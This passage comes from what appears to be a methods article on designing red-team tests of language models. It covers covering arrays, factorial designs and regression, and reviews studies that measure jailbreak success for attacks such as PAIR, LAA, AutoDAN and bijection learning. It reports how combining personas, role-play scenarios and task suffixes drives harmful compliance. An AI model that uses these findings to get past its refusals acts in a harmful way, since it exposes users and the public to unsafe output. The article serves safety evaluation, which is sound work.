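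The design still confounds each pairwise interaction with the three-way interaction of the other three features. A large result for one pair could come from the interaction among the other three, and two large effects in opposite directions could cancel out. Analysts usually accept this because three-way interactions are probably small. That assumption is harder to justify in red-teaming, where the team may be looking for a rare combination of three values.

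The design decides which prompts to run. To analyse the results, the team can use mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the effects of attributes while allowing some prompts to be more effective than others:

log-odds of failure = b₀ + b₁(role play) + b₂(Swahili) + b₃(role play and Swahili) + u

The terms in brackets are 1 if the prompt has that feature and 0 otherwise. The last term, u, varies between prompts but stays the same when the team repeats a prompt. With u left out, the rates of 2%, 10%, 8% and 40% give coefficients of −3.89, 1.69, 1.45 and 0.34. The last coefficient, b₃, is the interaction, and it equals the logarithm of the factor of 1.4 found earlier.

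Without u, the model would treat 20 repeats of one prompt as 20 separate prompts, and its confidence intervals would be too narrow. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses this kind of model because it ran each medical case 20 times. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) collected 47,408 ratings from 17 people on 2,904 replies to 726 adversarial prompts. Their model has a term like u for the prompt and another for the rater, so a strict rater or an unusually effective prompt is less likely to distort the comparison.

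These models have drawbacks for safety tests. If a combination has no failures, its estimated odds are zero and its coefficient heads towards minus infinity. A common remedy is to add a penalty, or a Bayesian prior, that pulls extreme coefficients towards zero. The results are also easy to misread because they describe a typical prompt rather than the average across prompts. If u has a standard deviation of 2, a combination may fail 2% of the time for a typical prompt but about 7% of the time on average, because a few prompts with high failure rates raise the average. The team should report the plain failure rates alongside the coefficients.

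A regression cannot undo confounding in the design. If only one row combines role play with a letter, and that row also has a nurse writing in French, no analysis can determine which pair caused the failures.

### Screening, then replication

A covering array can screen for suspicious rows, and a balanced design can then measure what is happening in them. *ENACT*, a clinical study described in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), similarly used a factorial design to choose the best candidates for later trials. It tested 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes to the feedback hospitals receive.

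Suppose the team writes five prompts for each row of the 100-row array for the screening stage, or 500 in total. It can then follow up on every row that has at least one flagged reply, or only on those with at least two.

| Share of the row's replies that the judge would flag | Chance of at least one flag in five | Chance of at least two flags in five |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (false alarms only) | 10% | 0.4% |
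| 10% | 41% | 8% |
| 40% | 92% | 66% |

If every reply is safe, the first rule still selects about ten rows. The second selects fewer than one on average, but it misses a third of the rows where the judge would flag 40% of replies. If a person reads every flagged reply, the team can use the first rule without following up false alarms. Both rules will miss most combinations with low failure rates.

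For each row that survives, the team pairs each suspicious value in the row with a neutral value for the same attribute. With five attributes, this gives 32 possible kinds of prompt, and the team uses the 16 that contain an odd number of suspicious values, including the original row. With 25 new prompts of each kind, the replication takes 400 prompts, and every combination of values for two attributes appears in 100 of them. A separate experiment on one pair of attributes would need 400 prompts to match this, whereas these 400 cover all ten pairs.

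The estimates should use only the new prompts. The team chose the row because it had failed, so its first results are likely to overstate its failure rate. For example, if the team selects rows with at least two failures out of five, any selected row with a true failure rate of 10% will have an observed rate of at least 40%.

The team should also choose the scale on which it will measure interactions before seeing the results, and correct for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, testing all 598 pairs at the 5% level would produce about 30 false discoveries even if no pair had an effect. If the team does not know how many prompts it will need, it can keep adding samples until the uncertainty intervals reach a width it chose beforehand, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests.

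If one pair stands out, the cause might instead be the three-way interaction confounded with it. Running the other 16 kinds of prompt completes the grid of 32 and lets the team tell the two effects apart.

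## Whether language-model failures depend on combinations of attributes

These methods can measure an interaction, but a team would not need them if each attribute affected the failure rate separately. To check whether attributes interact, researchers have to test values both alone and together, and publish the failure rate for each combination. Totals for one attribute at a time, such as ASTRAL's counts for each style, can't show this.

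Three studies from 2026 come closer to testing whether failures depend on combinations of attributes. One varies the model's persona and the attack, another varies the parts of a role-play prompt, and the third varies the risk category and the attack. Interactions are large in some models and almost absent in others.

### Persona and attack

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with different system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Five prompts each described a persona with one dominant trait: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. A sixth condition used no persona. Here a persona is a character the model is told to adopt, whereas in the five-attribute example it is the person the user claims to be.

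The researchers took 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and turned them into attack prompts with three published methods, PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN. They created the attack prompts without a persona and then reused them with every persona, so only the system prompt changed. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The experiment has 7 × 3 × 6 = 126 combinations of model, attack and persona, with 50 requests each.

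The largest increase came from the conscientious persona on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model:

| Attack | Success rate without a persona | Success rate with the conscientious persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 4% | 2% |
| LAA | 2% | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 16% | 16% |

(The paper's text says that this persona raised PAIR's success by 4 points, but its full results show a fall of 2.)

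LAA succeeded on one request without the persona and on 29 with it. The persona never caused a failure without an attack, so at least 28 of those 29 failures needed both the attack and the persona. This is a clear interaction, but a tester would be unlikely to guess it, because the persona describes an organised, dutiful and cautious person.

A tester who changes one attribute at a time can miss the effect of combining LAA with a persona. If the standard prompt uses PAIR without a persona, the tests will include every persona and every attack, but never LAA with a persona. The highest success rate the tester would find on this model is 16%.

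The result also held on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests, where the conscientious persona raised LAA's success from 1.5% to 54%. But on two other sets of harmful requests, LAA never succeeded against this model with any persona. Those tests judged success by searching replies for refusal phrases. This method doesn't explain the zeros, because it tends to count too many successes. In a comparison with human labels, it counted 53% of the replies that people considered harmless as successes. The failure therefore seems to depend on something about the AdvBench requests as well as on the persona and the attack.

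Park and colleagues also report that at least one persona beat the no-persona condition in 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack. A pairing counted if any one of its five personas did better, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. In nine of the 18, the best persona gained only 2 or 4 percentage points, or one or two requests out of 50.

With 50 requests, a paired test can't distinguish a change of less than 12 points from chance at the usual 5% level. Only 16 of the 105 comparisons between a persona and no persona show a change that large, of which seven are increases and nine are decreases. The agreeable persona, for example, cut AutoDAN's success on Llama 3.1 from 54% to 2%.

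The published rates can also be used to calculate how much the combination of attack and persona matters for each model, though the paper does not do this. Each model has 18 success rates, one for each attack with each persona. The variation among them consists of differences between attacks, differences between personas, and the interaction, which is the variation the first two do not explain.

| Model | Due to the attack | Due to the persona | Due to the combination |
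|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37% | 19% | 44% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 16% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B | about 99% each | under 1% each | under 1% each |

For four of the seven models, a tester could predict the success rates well without knowing the persona. For Llama 2 7B, the combination of attributes matters more than either attribute separately. Some of the variation attributed to the combination will be chance, since each rate comes from only 50 requests.

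The results for the four models in the last row are weaker evidence against interactions than they appear. LAA succeeded at least 90% of the time on Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna with or without a persona, so no persona could have raised its success rate by much. A weaker version of the attack might have shown a difference.

Averaging over models would hide the interaction. Across all seven models, the conscientious persona raised LAA's average success rate by about 4 points, but the rate rose only on Llama 2 7B. It stayed the same on one of the other models and fell on the remaining five.

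The wording of a persona also matters. On Llama 2 13B, the original agreeable persona lowered LAA's success from 14% to 6%, but ten rewordings of it averaged 18%. A tester with only the original wording would have concluded that agreeableness makes the model safer. However, the five personas kept the same order on average after rewording, with openness the most dangerous and agreeableness the least, so their effects did not come only from the wording.

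Park and colleagues also tried 15 ordinary role prompts that users had shared online, such as "English Tutor". All 15 raised LAA's success rate on Llama 2 7B, from 2% without a role to between 10% and 86%. For this model, having any role may matter more than which role it is. The roles ranked differently on the two Llama 2 models. The data analyst role gave a success rate of 74% on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one, while the philosophy tutor role gave 24% and 64%.

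All seven models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment still shows that an attack and a harmless-looking persona can together cause failures that neither causes alone.

### The parts of a role-play prompt

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) split role-play prompts into three attributes that can each be present or absent: a persona, a scenario that surrounds the request, and a suffix that contains the task, rules and output instructions. They tested all eight combinations, including the plain request.

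The team wrote four role-play prompts on different themes and used them with 457 harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench datasets. They tested four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. The judge classified each reply as refusal, harmful compliance, or other. The table shows the averages for the first three models.

| Parts included | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
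|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Each part alone has a modest effect on a plain request. The scenario raises the harmful compliance rate by 5.4 percentage points and the suffix raises it by 12.5. If these effects were additive, the rate with both would be 31.8%. The observed rate is 65.8%, an interaction of 34 points. The other two pairs also exceed their additive predictions, by 27 points for persona with scenario and 21 for persona with suffix.

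The scenario and suffix no longer reinforce each other once the persona is present. Adding their separate effects to the result for the persona alone gives a predicted 83.7%, slightly more than the observed 80.2%. With Qwen3 included, Chowdhury and colleagues estimate the interaction between scenario and suffix at +35.0 points without the persona (95% interval 33 to 37) and −9.2 points with it (−11 to −7).

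The 100% limit on compliance helps explain the change of sign. If all the separate effects and all three pairwise interactions applied in full, compliance with the complete prompt would be 118%, so at least one interaction had to shrink when the third part was present. On the odds scale, the averages in the table also show an increase without a persona, but only a small reversal with one. The scenario and suffix together multiply the odds of compliance by 3.6 times as much as their separate effects predict when there is no persona, and by 0.8 times as much when there is one.

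Possible errors in the labels are a bigger problem. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies, or 16%, as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how far their estimates could move if every uncertain reply and every reply in the "other" group were mislabeled in whichever direction changed the result most. The interaction could then be anywhere from −10 to +64 points without the persona, and from −76 to +54 with it.

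These are extreme cases, because the errors would have to line up almost perfectly. If only the "other" labels can change, the interaction without the persona stays between +11 and +52 points. Even in the worst case, adding the scenario to the suffix raises harmful compliance by at least 10 points, and adding the suffix to the scenario raises it by at least 18. However, these calculations depend on the judge being right wherever it was confident, and the researchers report no independent human check of a representative sample of the labels.

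The definition of failure also affects which combination looks most dangerous. Combining a scenario with a persona or with a suffix gives almost the same refusal rate, about 24%, but harmful compliance is 15 points higher with the suffix. The strongest interaction would be between persona and scenario (36 points) if every reply without a refusal counted as a failure, but it is between scenario and suffix when only replies with harmful content count.

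The effect of role play also differed between the two sets of requests:

| Source of requests | Plain request | Complete role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.5% | 91% |
| HarmBench | 26% | 75% |

These are average rates of harmful compliance over the four models. The models comply with the AdvBench requests much less often than with the others when the requests are plain, but more often inside a role play. Because the order reverses, this interaction would appear on any of the usual scales. A team that dropped the AdvBench requests because the models almost always refused them in a plain test would lose the requests on which role play works best.

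It is less clear how far the results apply to attributes such as language and format. The three parts are passages from prompts that were each written as a whole. A persona without a scenario or task may look unfinished, so part of the interaction may arise because the other parts complete the text. Language and format don't depend on each other in this way.

### Risk category and attack

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They sent the models 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 risk categories, then sent the requests again, disguised using 12 attacks. They left one attack out of the analysis because the automated judge couldn't handle it properly.

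Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The increase was far from even:

| Risk category | Plain | Under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | +15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | +14.2 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.9% | 20.5% | +11.6 |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% | +4.1 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.1% | 16.1% | +2.0 |
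| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 |

Attacks increased unsafe replies most in the risk categories that had the fewest unsafe replies to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these categories have the most refusal behaviour for an attack to bypass. If risk category and attack had separate, additive effects, the increase would be about the same in every category.

The results are also good evidence that some kinds of attack are more effective on average. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured wrapper did so 32.8%. The rates for four other groups, which included encoding tricks and small changes to the wording, were between 12.0% and 14.9%.

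But these are averages over all the risk categories. The paper doesn't report the rate for each attack within each category, so it can't show whether, for example, role play works especially well for weapons. If every attack ran on every request, each pairing of an attack and a category would have 192 replies, enough to detect large interactions.

The differences between categories also need some caution, because each plain rate comes from 192 replies, 24 from each of eight systems. For sexual content, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, even if the replies are independent. The fall of 2.6 points is therefore no evidence that attacks make the systems safer on sexual content. The rise of 15 points for violent crimes is too large to be explained by sampling error.

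But judge errors could account for part of that rise. In a check against human labels, the judge flagged 37.9% of safe replies and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Its false-alarm rate across the whole benchmark must be lower than 37.9%, because it flagged only 18.65% of all the replies to attacks, and using 37.9% in the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a negative failure rate. Nobody knows how much lower the actual rate is, or whether it is the same for plain and disguised requests.

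Maple and colleagues say that replies to attacks are harder to judge. As a hypothetical example, if the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies to plain requests and 12% of safe replies to attacks, the failure rate in a category with no real failures would appear to rise by 11 percentage points under attack. This risk is greatest for categories such as violent crimes, where almost all replies to plain requests are safe.

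The selection of requests also affected the plain rates, which don't describe typical requests in each category. The team kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of 12 systems, then favoured those that most of the systems had answered safely.

The effect of the attacks also depended heavily on the system. The attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies by about 21 points on average for the three smaller systems. The rate fell for three of the five larger systems, and the overall figures imply that the average change for all five was close to zero. The larger systems may have refused because they recognised the attacks, but they may also have failed to understand some disguised requests.

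### Small effects that add up to a threshold

Failure rates can show an interaction even when the attributes don't affect each other inside the model. This can happen when each attribute adds separately to a score and the model fails once the total passes a threshold, as in the earlier example of points for pressure.

As an invented example, suppose requests' scores follow a bell curve. Without any attack, the average request scores two standard deviations below the threshold. Four attribute values each raise a request's score by one standard deviation.

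| Values present | Requests that fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 98% |

Two of these values together cause 50% of requests to fail, 20 points more than their separate effects predict. When the other two values are already present, adding the same pair brings the failure rate to 98%, 20 points less than the predicted 118%. The interaction in the failure rate changes sign even though the four values' effects on the score are exactly additive. The role-play study found a similar reversal.

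Park and colleagues have some evidence for such a score. They recorded the internal state of Llama 2 13B just before each reply and trained a simple classifier to predict whether an attack would succeed. Given one success and one failure, the classifier ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. A persona's average score had a correlation of 0.94 with its success rate. When the researchers used the same classifier to score the 15 shared role prompts, the correlation fell to 0.61, so the score may partly reflect features of the original personas. They also caution that the correlation doesn't prove the score causes the model to comply.

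The role-play study tested for causes by editing the models' internal states. When the prompt had a scenario and a suffix but no persona, moving the state towards its average for prompts without the scenario reduced harmful compliance in all four models, by 13 to 72 points. With the persona present, the reductions were smaller, and Qwen3 showed almost no change. A threshold could also explain this, since a prompt with more parts would be further past the threshold and harder to bring back below it. But the edits also made the models refuse harmless requests. Without the persona, these refusals rose by 87 points in Gemma, so the edits weren't acting only on a judgement about harm.

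The result for Llama 2 7B is harder to explain this way. Without a persona, PAIR and LAA had nearly the same success rates, 4% and 2%. If the conscientious persona added the same amount to the score under both attacks, both rates should have risen, but only LAA's did.

One possible explanation is that LAA brought many requests close to the threshold, while PAIR left most of them far below it. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased LAA's success rate without a persona from 2% to 20%, while PAIR showed no clear trend. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, and a specific interaction between LAA and the persona is also possible.

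A team could measure each attribute separately and predict which combinations are dangerous if the attributes' effects on a score add up. But if particular combinations have effects of their own, the team has to test those combinations.

### Language and changes to refused requests

None of these experiments combines language with attack style or format. The role-play study used only English requests, and Park and colleagues excluded shared role prompts that were not in English or that asked for replies in another language. SORRY-Bench includes translations and writing styles but, as its input model shows, never combines them. Its results can therefore show that a model is weaker in one language, but not whether role play makes that weakness worse.

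A study of this interaction would need to check the judge separately in each language and use several prompts for each combination. The mixed model that Van Doren and Ford used to study multimodal attacks would suit the analysis.

The most relevant evidence on more recent closed models comes from Moshood and colleagues, who altered requests that Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 had refused and confirmed 19 failures. Changing a request can therefore be enough to cause a failure, even without combining attack styles. But an alteration can change several attributes at once, as it did in the example about slurs, so a single pair of prompts doesn't show how many of the changes were necessary.

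The small number of failures also makes interactions hard to study. If 19 failures were spread over dozens of pairs of attribute values, most pairs would have none or one. A team studying interactions in a model that rarely fails would need far more prompts, or would have to start with attacks that already work some of the time.

### How many attributes a failure needs

NIST's researchers could read a bug report and count the conditions that caused a failure. For a language model, the equivalent count would be the size of the smallest set of attribute values that still makes a failing request fail. None of the three studies reports this count, but two contain enough information for a rough estimate.

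The simplest case is Llama 2 7B with LAA and the conscientious persona, where at least 28 of 29 failures needed both. This was the most extreme increase among the 105 comparisons, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

The role-play results allow a broader estimate if adding a part to the prompt never turns a failure back into a safe reply. Any request that fails with the scenario alone would then also fail with the scenario and suffix, and with any larger combination up to the complete prompt. The average rates would therefore limit how many failures could have needed one, two or three parts.

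At least 26.4% of requests must fail with no more than one part, because that many fail with the suffix alone. The share can't be more than 35.6%, which is the rate for plain requests plus the three separate increases. Similarly, at least 65.8% must fail with no more than two parts. Dividing these figures by the 80.2% that fail with the complete prompt gives:

| Parts needed | Share of failures with the complete prompt |
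|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| At most one | 33% to 44% |
| At most two | 82% to 100% |
| All three | 0% to 18% |

More than half of the failures therefore needed at least two parts, and most needed no more than two. This resembles NIST's figures for software, where two factors were enough to cause 62% to 97% of failures. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the harmful request is present in every test, and counting it as a factor would add one to each number of parts.

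The assumption is also unlikely to hold for every request. An elaborate persona could make a model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered, as some personas in the other study seem to have done. The uncertain labels also affect these shares.

Chowdhury and colleagues include the label for each reply in their supplementary material, so another researcher should be able to check which of the eight combinations made each request fail and get a more exact count. The models always output the most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness, but each result still comes from a single run.

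Even an exact count would cover only three attributes, so it couldn't reveal failures that need four or more. Measuring how common these failures are in language models would require a grid with at least four attributes, such as language, format, persona and attack style, and several independently written prompts in each cell.

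## Covering arrays compared with other ways to spend a test budget

Even if a model's failures depend on combinations of attributes, a covering array is only worth using if it finds more failures than the same number of prompts chosen another way. The simplest alternative is to choose prompts at random. Software researchers have compared the two and found that the covering array's advantage is often smaller than one might expect.

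### Random tests for software

Arcuri and Briand (2012), in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*, proved theorems about the chance that random tests find a fault that needs a particular combination of settings. When there are no constraints on which settings can be combined, random testing becomes more effective as the number of settings grows and approaches the effectiveness of combinatorial testing.

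The reason is easiest to see for pairs. Adding attributes doesn't change a random test's chance of containing a given pair, but it makes the covering array longer, so a random set of the same size is more likely to include the pair. The table uses the arrays that Cohen and colleagues reported for three-valued attributes.

| Number of attributes | Rows in a pairwise array | Chance that as many random tests include a given pair |
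|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 65% |
| 13 | 15 | 83% |
| 40 | 21 | 92% |

The covering array includes every pair of attribute values, so its advantage over random sampling is greatest when there are few attributes, as is usually the case in prompt models. In the five-attribute example, random sampling had only a 63% chance of including a given pair of risk category and attack style.

Arcuri and Briand also note that random testing still has a minimum chance of finding a fault when the budget is too small for a complete array. If the team can run only 40 prompts, a random set has a 33% chance of including a given pair of category and style, while the first 40 rows of an array have no guaranteed minimum chance. The team can fix this by randomly assigning values to the numbers in the array and running the rows in random order. The first 40 rows of the 100-row array then have a 40% chance of including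 the pair, slightly higher than the random set's.

With constraints, random testing can do arbitrarily worse. Suppose the team allows misspellings only in English prompts from a student asking for a letter. Only one of the grid's 21,610 allowed cells then combines fraud with misspellings. A random sample of 100 cells has about a 0.5% chance of including that cell, whereas a covering array must include it. The team could avoid this problem by picking the category and style before the other values, but a good order may be hard to find when many constraints overlap.

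*Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* compared how well the three methods hit combinations that trigger failures. When the array's strength matched the size of the combination, the difference was normally only 10% to 30%. Adaptive random testing, which spreads the tests out as Qin and colleagues did, can greatly improve on plain random testing, but the benefit depends on the implementation.

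### When the combination fails only sometimes

The calculations so far assume that a test exposes the fault whenever it contains the combination. A language model may fail only some of the time, and the array's advantage shrinks as the failure rate falls. The table compares one run of the 100-row array to 100 random prompts, for a single harmful pair of category and style.

| Failure rate of the pair | Array finds a failure | Random prompts find a failure |
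|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 20% | 20% | 18% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 4.9% |

The array contains exactly one prompt with the harmful pair. The random set also contains one on average, but it may contain none or several. The array therefore only removes the risk of having none, which matters little if a single prompt would probably miss the failure anyway.

Repeating the array doesn't restore its advantage over random prompts. With 5,900 prompts, the repeated array has a 95.2% chance of exposing a pair that fails 5% of the time, compared with 94.8% for a random set. If there are no constraints and the model fails rarely, the team should expect to find about as many failures with either method.

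### M³-Test

Wan and Wang (2026) compared covering arrays with other methods in *M3-Test*, using models that answer questions about images. They took 1,500 questions from three public datasets and altered both the images and the text. Image changes were blur, noise, compression, and altered brightness or contrast. Text changes were typing errors, letters replaced by those on neighbouring keys, characters misread as in a bad scan, altered spacing and punctuation, and random capitals. Each kind of change had four strengths.

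Every question had an original version, 20 versions with only the image changed, 20 with only the text changed, and 400 with both changed. The researchers ran all of them on four open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, producing 2.6 million answers. They could then work out the results any smaller test set would have given, and so compare every method on the same questions, models and judge.

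For each model, the analysis covered only questions the model answered correctly in the original version and in all 40 single-change versions. When the image and text changed together, Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one test on 29% of these questions, Qwen3-VL on 26%, LLaVA on 21% and BLIP-2 on 61%, though only 145 questions qualified for BLIP-2. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" with slight blur and with a mild text error, but answered "brown" with both.

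The failures were also sparse. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on the two Qwen models failed, and an affected question failed on about seven of its 400 combinations on average. Most of the failures were not random variation, since about 90% of the failed tests failed again when the researchers reran them, compared with fewer than 1% of matched tests that had originally passed.

They then asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with 25 combined tests per question. The grid's four attributes are the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the text change. Since there are five kinds of each change, a pairwise array needs at least 25 rows. They built 64 such arrays and compared them with three alternatives. Uniform sampling chose combinations at random, strongest-first began with the most severe changes, and the learned order ranked combinations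 by how often they had caused failures in the other three models on different images.

| Model | Uniform sampling | Pairwise arrays, average | Pairwise arrays, worst to best | Strongest-first | Learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 44% to 60% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 55% | 47% to 64% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 41% to 61% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 47% to 67% | 68% | 80% |

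On average, the arrays found 6 to 15 percentage points more of the affected questions than uniform sampling did. But for two models, the worst array did worse than uniform sampling, and the best array never beat strongest-first. Some changes leave a short question as it was, so the researchers replaced duplicate tests with further combinations in strongest-first order, which may have improved the arrays' results.

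Coverage was a poor guide to finding failures here. A pairwise array contains all 121 pairs of values in the grid. The 25 strongest combinations contain only 46 of them (38%), because they use one strength for the image and one for the text, yet they found more failures. To cover every pair, an array has to use weaker changes in most of its rows, and only one to four of its 25 rows have both changes at full strength.

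Wan and Wang found that failures occurred at particular settings of all four attributes. Pairwise coverage would have been enough if certain pairs of values caused failures regardless of the other two attributes. Only the full grid of 400 combinations covers every four-attribute setting, and strongest-first only reached the failure-prone part of the grid sooner.

Strength alone didn't explain which combinations caused failures. Each strength level was a separate edit, so a stronger text change could alter different letters from a weaker one. A question that passed all 40 single changes and the 25 strongest combinations still had a 14% chance of failing elsewhere in the grid on Qwen2.5-VL and 11% on Qwen3-VL. Keeping the image change at full strength and lowering the text change by one step exposed more than half of the affected Qwen2.5-VL questions that the strongest combinations had missed.

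The learned order was most useful with a very small budget. After ten tests, it had found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, compared with about 30% for strongest-first. Strongest-first probably found fewer partly because many combinations were equally strong and the researchers broke ties in a fixed order, so its first ten tests covered only two of the five kinds of image change. After 200 tests, the methods had found nearly the same number.

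However, the earlier results take many queries to collect. Checking a new model on 300 questions took about 10,000 to 13,000 queries, including the single-change tests. Collecting data from other models to build an order took another 327,000 to 420,000. Using such an order makes sense only if a team already has the data or will reuse the order many times.

### How far this applies to safety prompts

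Strongest-first testing needs attributes whose values have a natural order. A tester can expect heavy blur to cause more errors than light blur, but French and Swahili, a nurse and a student, or a letter and a list have no such order. Without earlier results, a red team usually has to choose between an array and a random set. The results in *M3-Test* favour the array, but most of the failures in that study recurred when the researchers repeated the test. The array's lead would probably be smaller for harmful replies that appear only occasionally.

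*M3-Test* also gave every question its own 25 tests. A team copying this design would keep one harmful request fixed and cover the style, persona, language and format around it. That takes at least 80 prompts per request, or 4,000 for 50 requests. The results would show which requests are vulnerable to some disguise. The 100-row array can't show this because it has only one prompt per pair of category and style.

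A learned order doesn't need attributes with a natural order, so it could suit safety prompts better than strongest-first. In tests with ordinary image and text errors, an order learned from other models did about as well for LLaVA and both Qwen models as one learned from the same model. Red-teaming may differ because developers train their models to refuse attacks that worked before, so the combinations at the top of an old list may be the ones they have fixed. The retrained model in Rainbow Teaming almost always resisted the old prompts but often failed in a new search. In persona experiments by Park and colleagues, the most dangerous roles also differed between two versions of Llama 2.

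A cautious team can keep the full array and use old results to choose which rows to run first or repeat most often. That way, it still tests combinations that were safe on earlier models.

### Reporting the mean, best and union

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, look at how researchers report attacks that have adjustable settings. A paper often gives the success rate for the best setting. They propose reporting the mean over all tested settings as well, together with the union, the share of harmful requests that succeed with at least one setting. They also summarise the gap between best and mean as:

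(best − mean) / best

A value of 0 means every setting works equally well, and a value near 1 means the best setting is far from typical.

The experiments tested two attacks on 100 requests from the HarmBench dataset. PAIR has a language model rewrite a request over several rounds, and the experiments varied the persuasion template and the number of rounds. Bijection learning teaches the target model a letter code through examples, then sends the request in that code. For this attack, the experiments varied how many letters the code leaves unchanged and the number of teaching examples.

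| Attack and model | Settings | Mean | Best | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 52% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 36 | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 3% | 17% | 43% |

The best setting for bijection learning on Mistral left all 26 letters unchanged, so it didn't disguise the request. Anyone who saw only the 81% success rate would probably attribute it to the encoding. Guessing which attacks are stronger is also risky. Full encoding with ten teaching examples never succeeded on any of the three models, although a tester might expect more encoding and more examples to work better.

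The union is harder to interpret, because more attempts alone can raise it. After one round of PAIR on Mistral, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. If their successes were independent, 49% of requests would succeed with at least one template, and the observed figure was 48%. After three rounds, the same calculation gives 93%, and the observed figure was 88%. Maple and colleagues conclude that different templates reach different requests. But running one template three times might have produced a similar gain, and their experiment did not test this.

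False alarms can also inflate the union, since the judge gets 36 chances to wrongly flag a safe request. That probably didn't happen much here, because 24 of the settings produced no flagged replies on Qwen3 or Llama 3.1, out of 2,400 replies from each model.

These measures require different kinds of sampling when the grid is too large to run in full. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the mean. So does a covering array, if there are no constraints and the team randomly assigns the values to the array's numbers. Neither reliably finds the best setting, which may be a single cell. Apart from judge errors, the union over any subset of the grid is a lower bound on the union over the full grid, and it cannot fall as the team tests more settings. Two unions are therefore comparable only if they come from the same grid and the same number of tries.

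### Letting earlier results choose the next test

A team can also change its plan during the test. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a third model judges the reply. The system uses the result to help choose the next prompt.

The system first scans all 12 risk categories. In many later rounds, it uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random failure rate for each category from the range that its results so far make plausible, then tests the category with the highest draw. After 8 failures in 20 tests, the draws average 41%, and after none in 20 they average about 5%. An untested category can draw any rate from 0% to 100%, so it can still be chosen. The prompt writer must also vary features such as persona, language and format, so that it doesn't send near-copies of one successful prompt.

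Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 1,000 rounds on text tasks and 3,200 on tasks with simulated tools. The targets included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They report more failures and higher average risk for every target than with the original benchmark prompts. The failures included invented facts and excessive refusals as well as harmful compliance, so the failure rates aren't comparable with the attack success rates above.

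This comparison doesn't show how much the adaptive choice of category helped, because the system also had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the prompts and the baseline didn't. A covering array or a random plan with the same rewriter would have been a better control.

In a separate experiment on Kimi K2.6, the average failure rate ranged from 13% when Gemini wrote the prompts to 58% when GPT-5.5 did. With GPT-5.5 writing every prompt, the measured rate ranged from 28% to 77% depending on the judge, whose verdicts also steered the later rounds. A team comparing ways to choose combinations should therefore use the same writer and judge for every method.

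### Matching the method to the aim

If the team only wants to find some failure, perhaps to show that a model isn't ready for release, adaptive testing is the natural choice. It can start with past failures and concentrate on the kinds of prompts that produce more. Testing with a covering array would keep using prompts on combinations that show no sign of failure.

But a method that finds more failures may still be more likely to miss a weakness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model fails on 20% of role-play prompts and 10% of misspelled Swahili prompts. With ten prompts per row, the 100-row array uses 1,000 prompts and finds about 20 role-play failures. An adaptive method that uses 700 of its 1,000 prompts on role play finds about 140. If it spreads the other 300 evenly, only about four are in misspelled Swahili, which gives it a 34% chance of exposing that weakness. The array has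 at least ten such prompts, so its chance is at least 65%.

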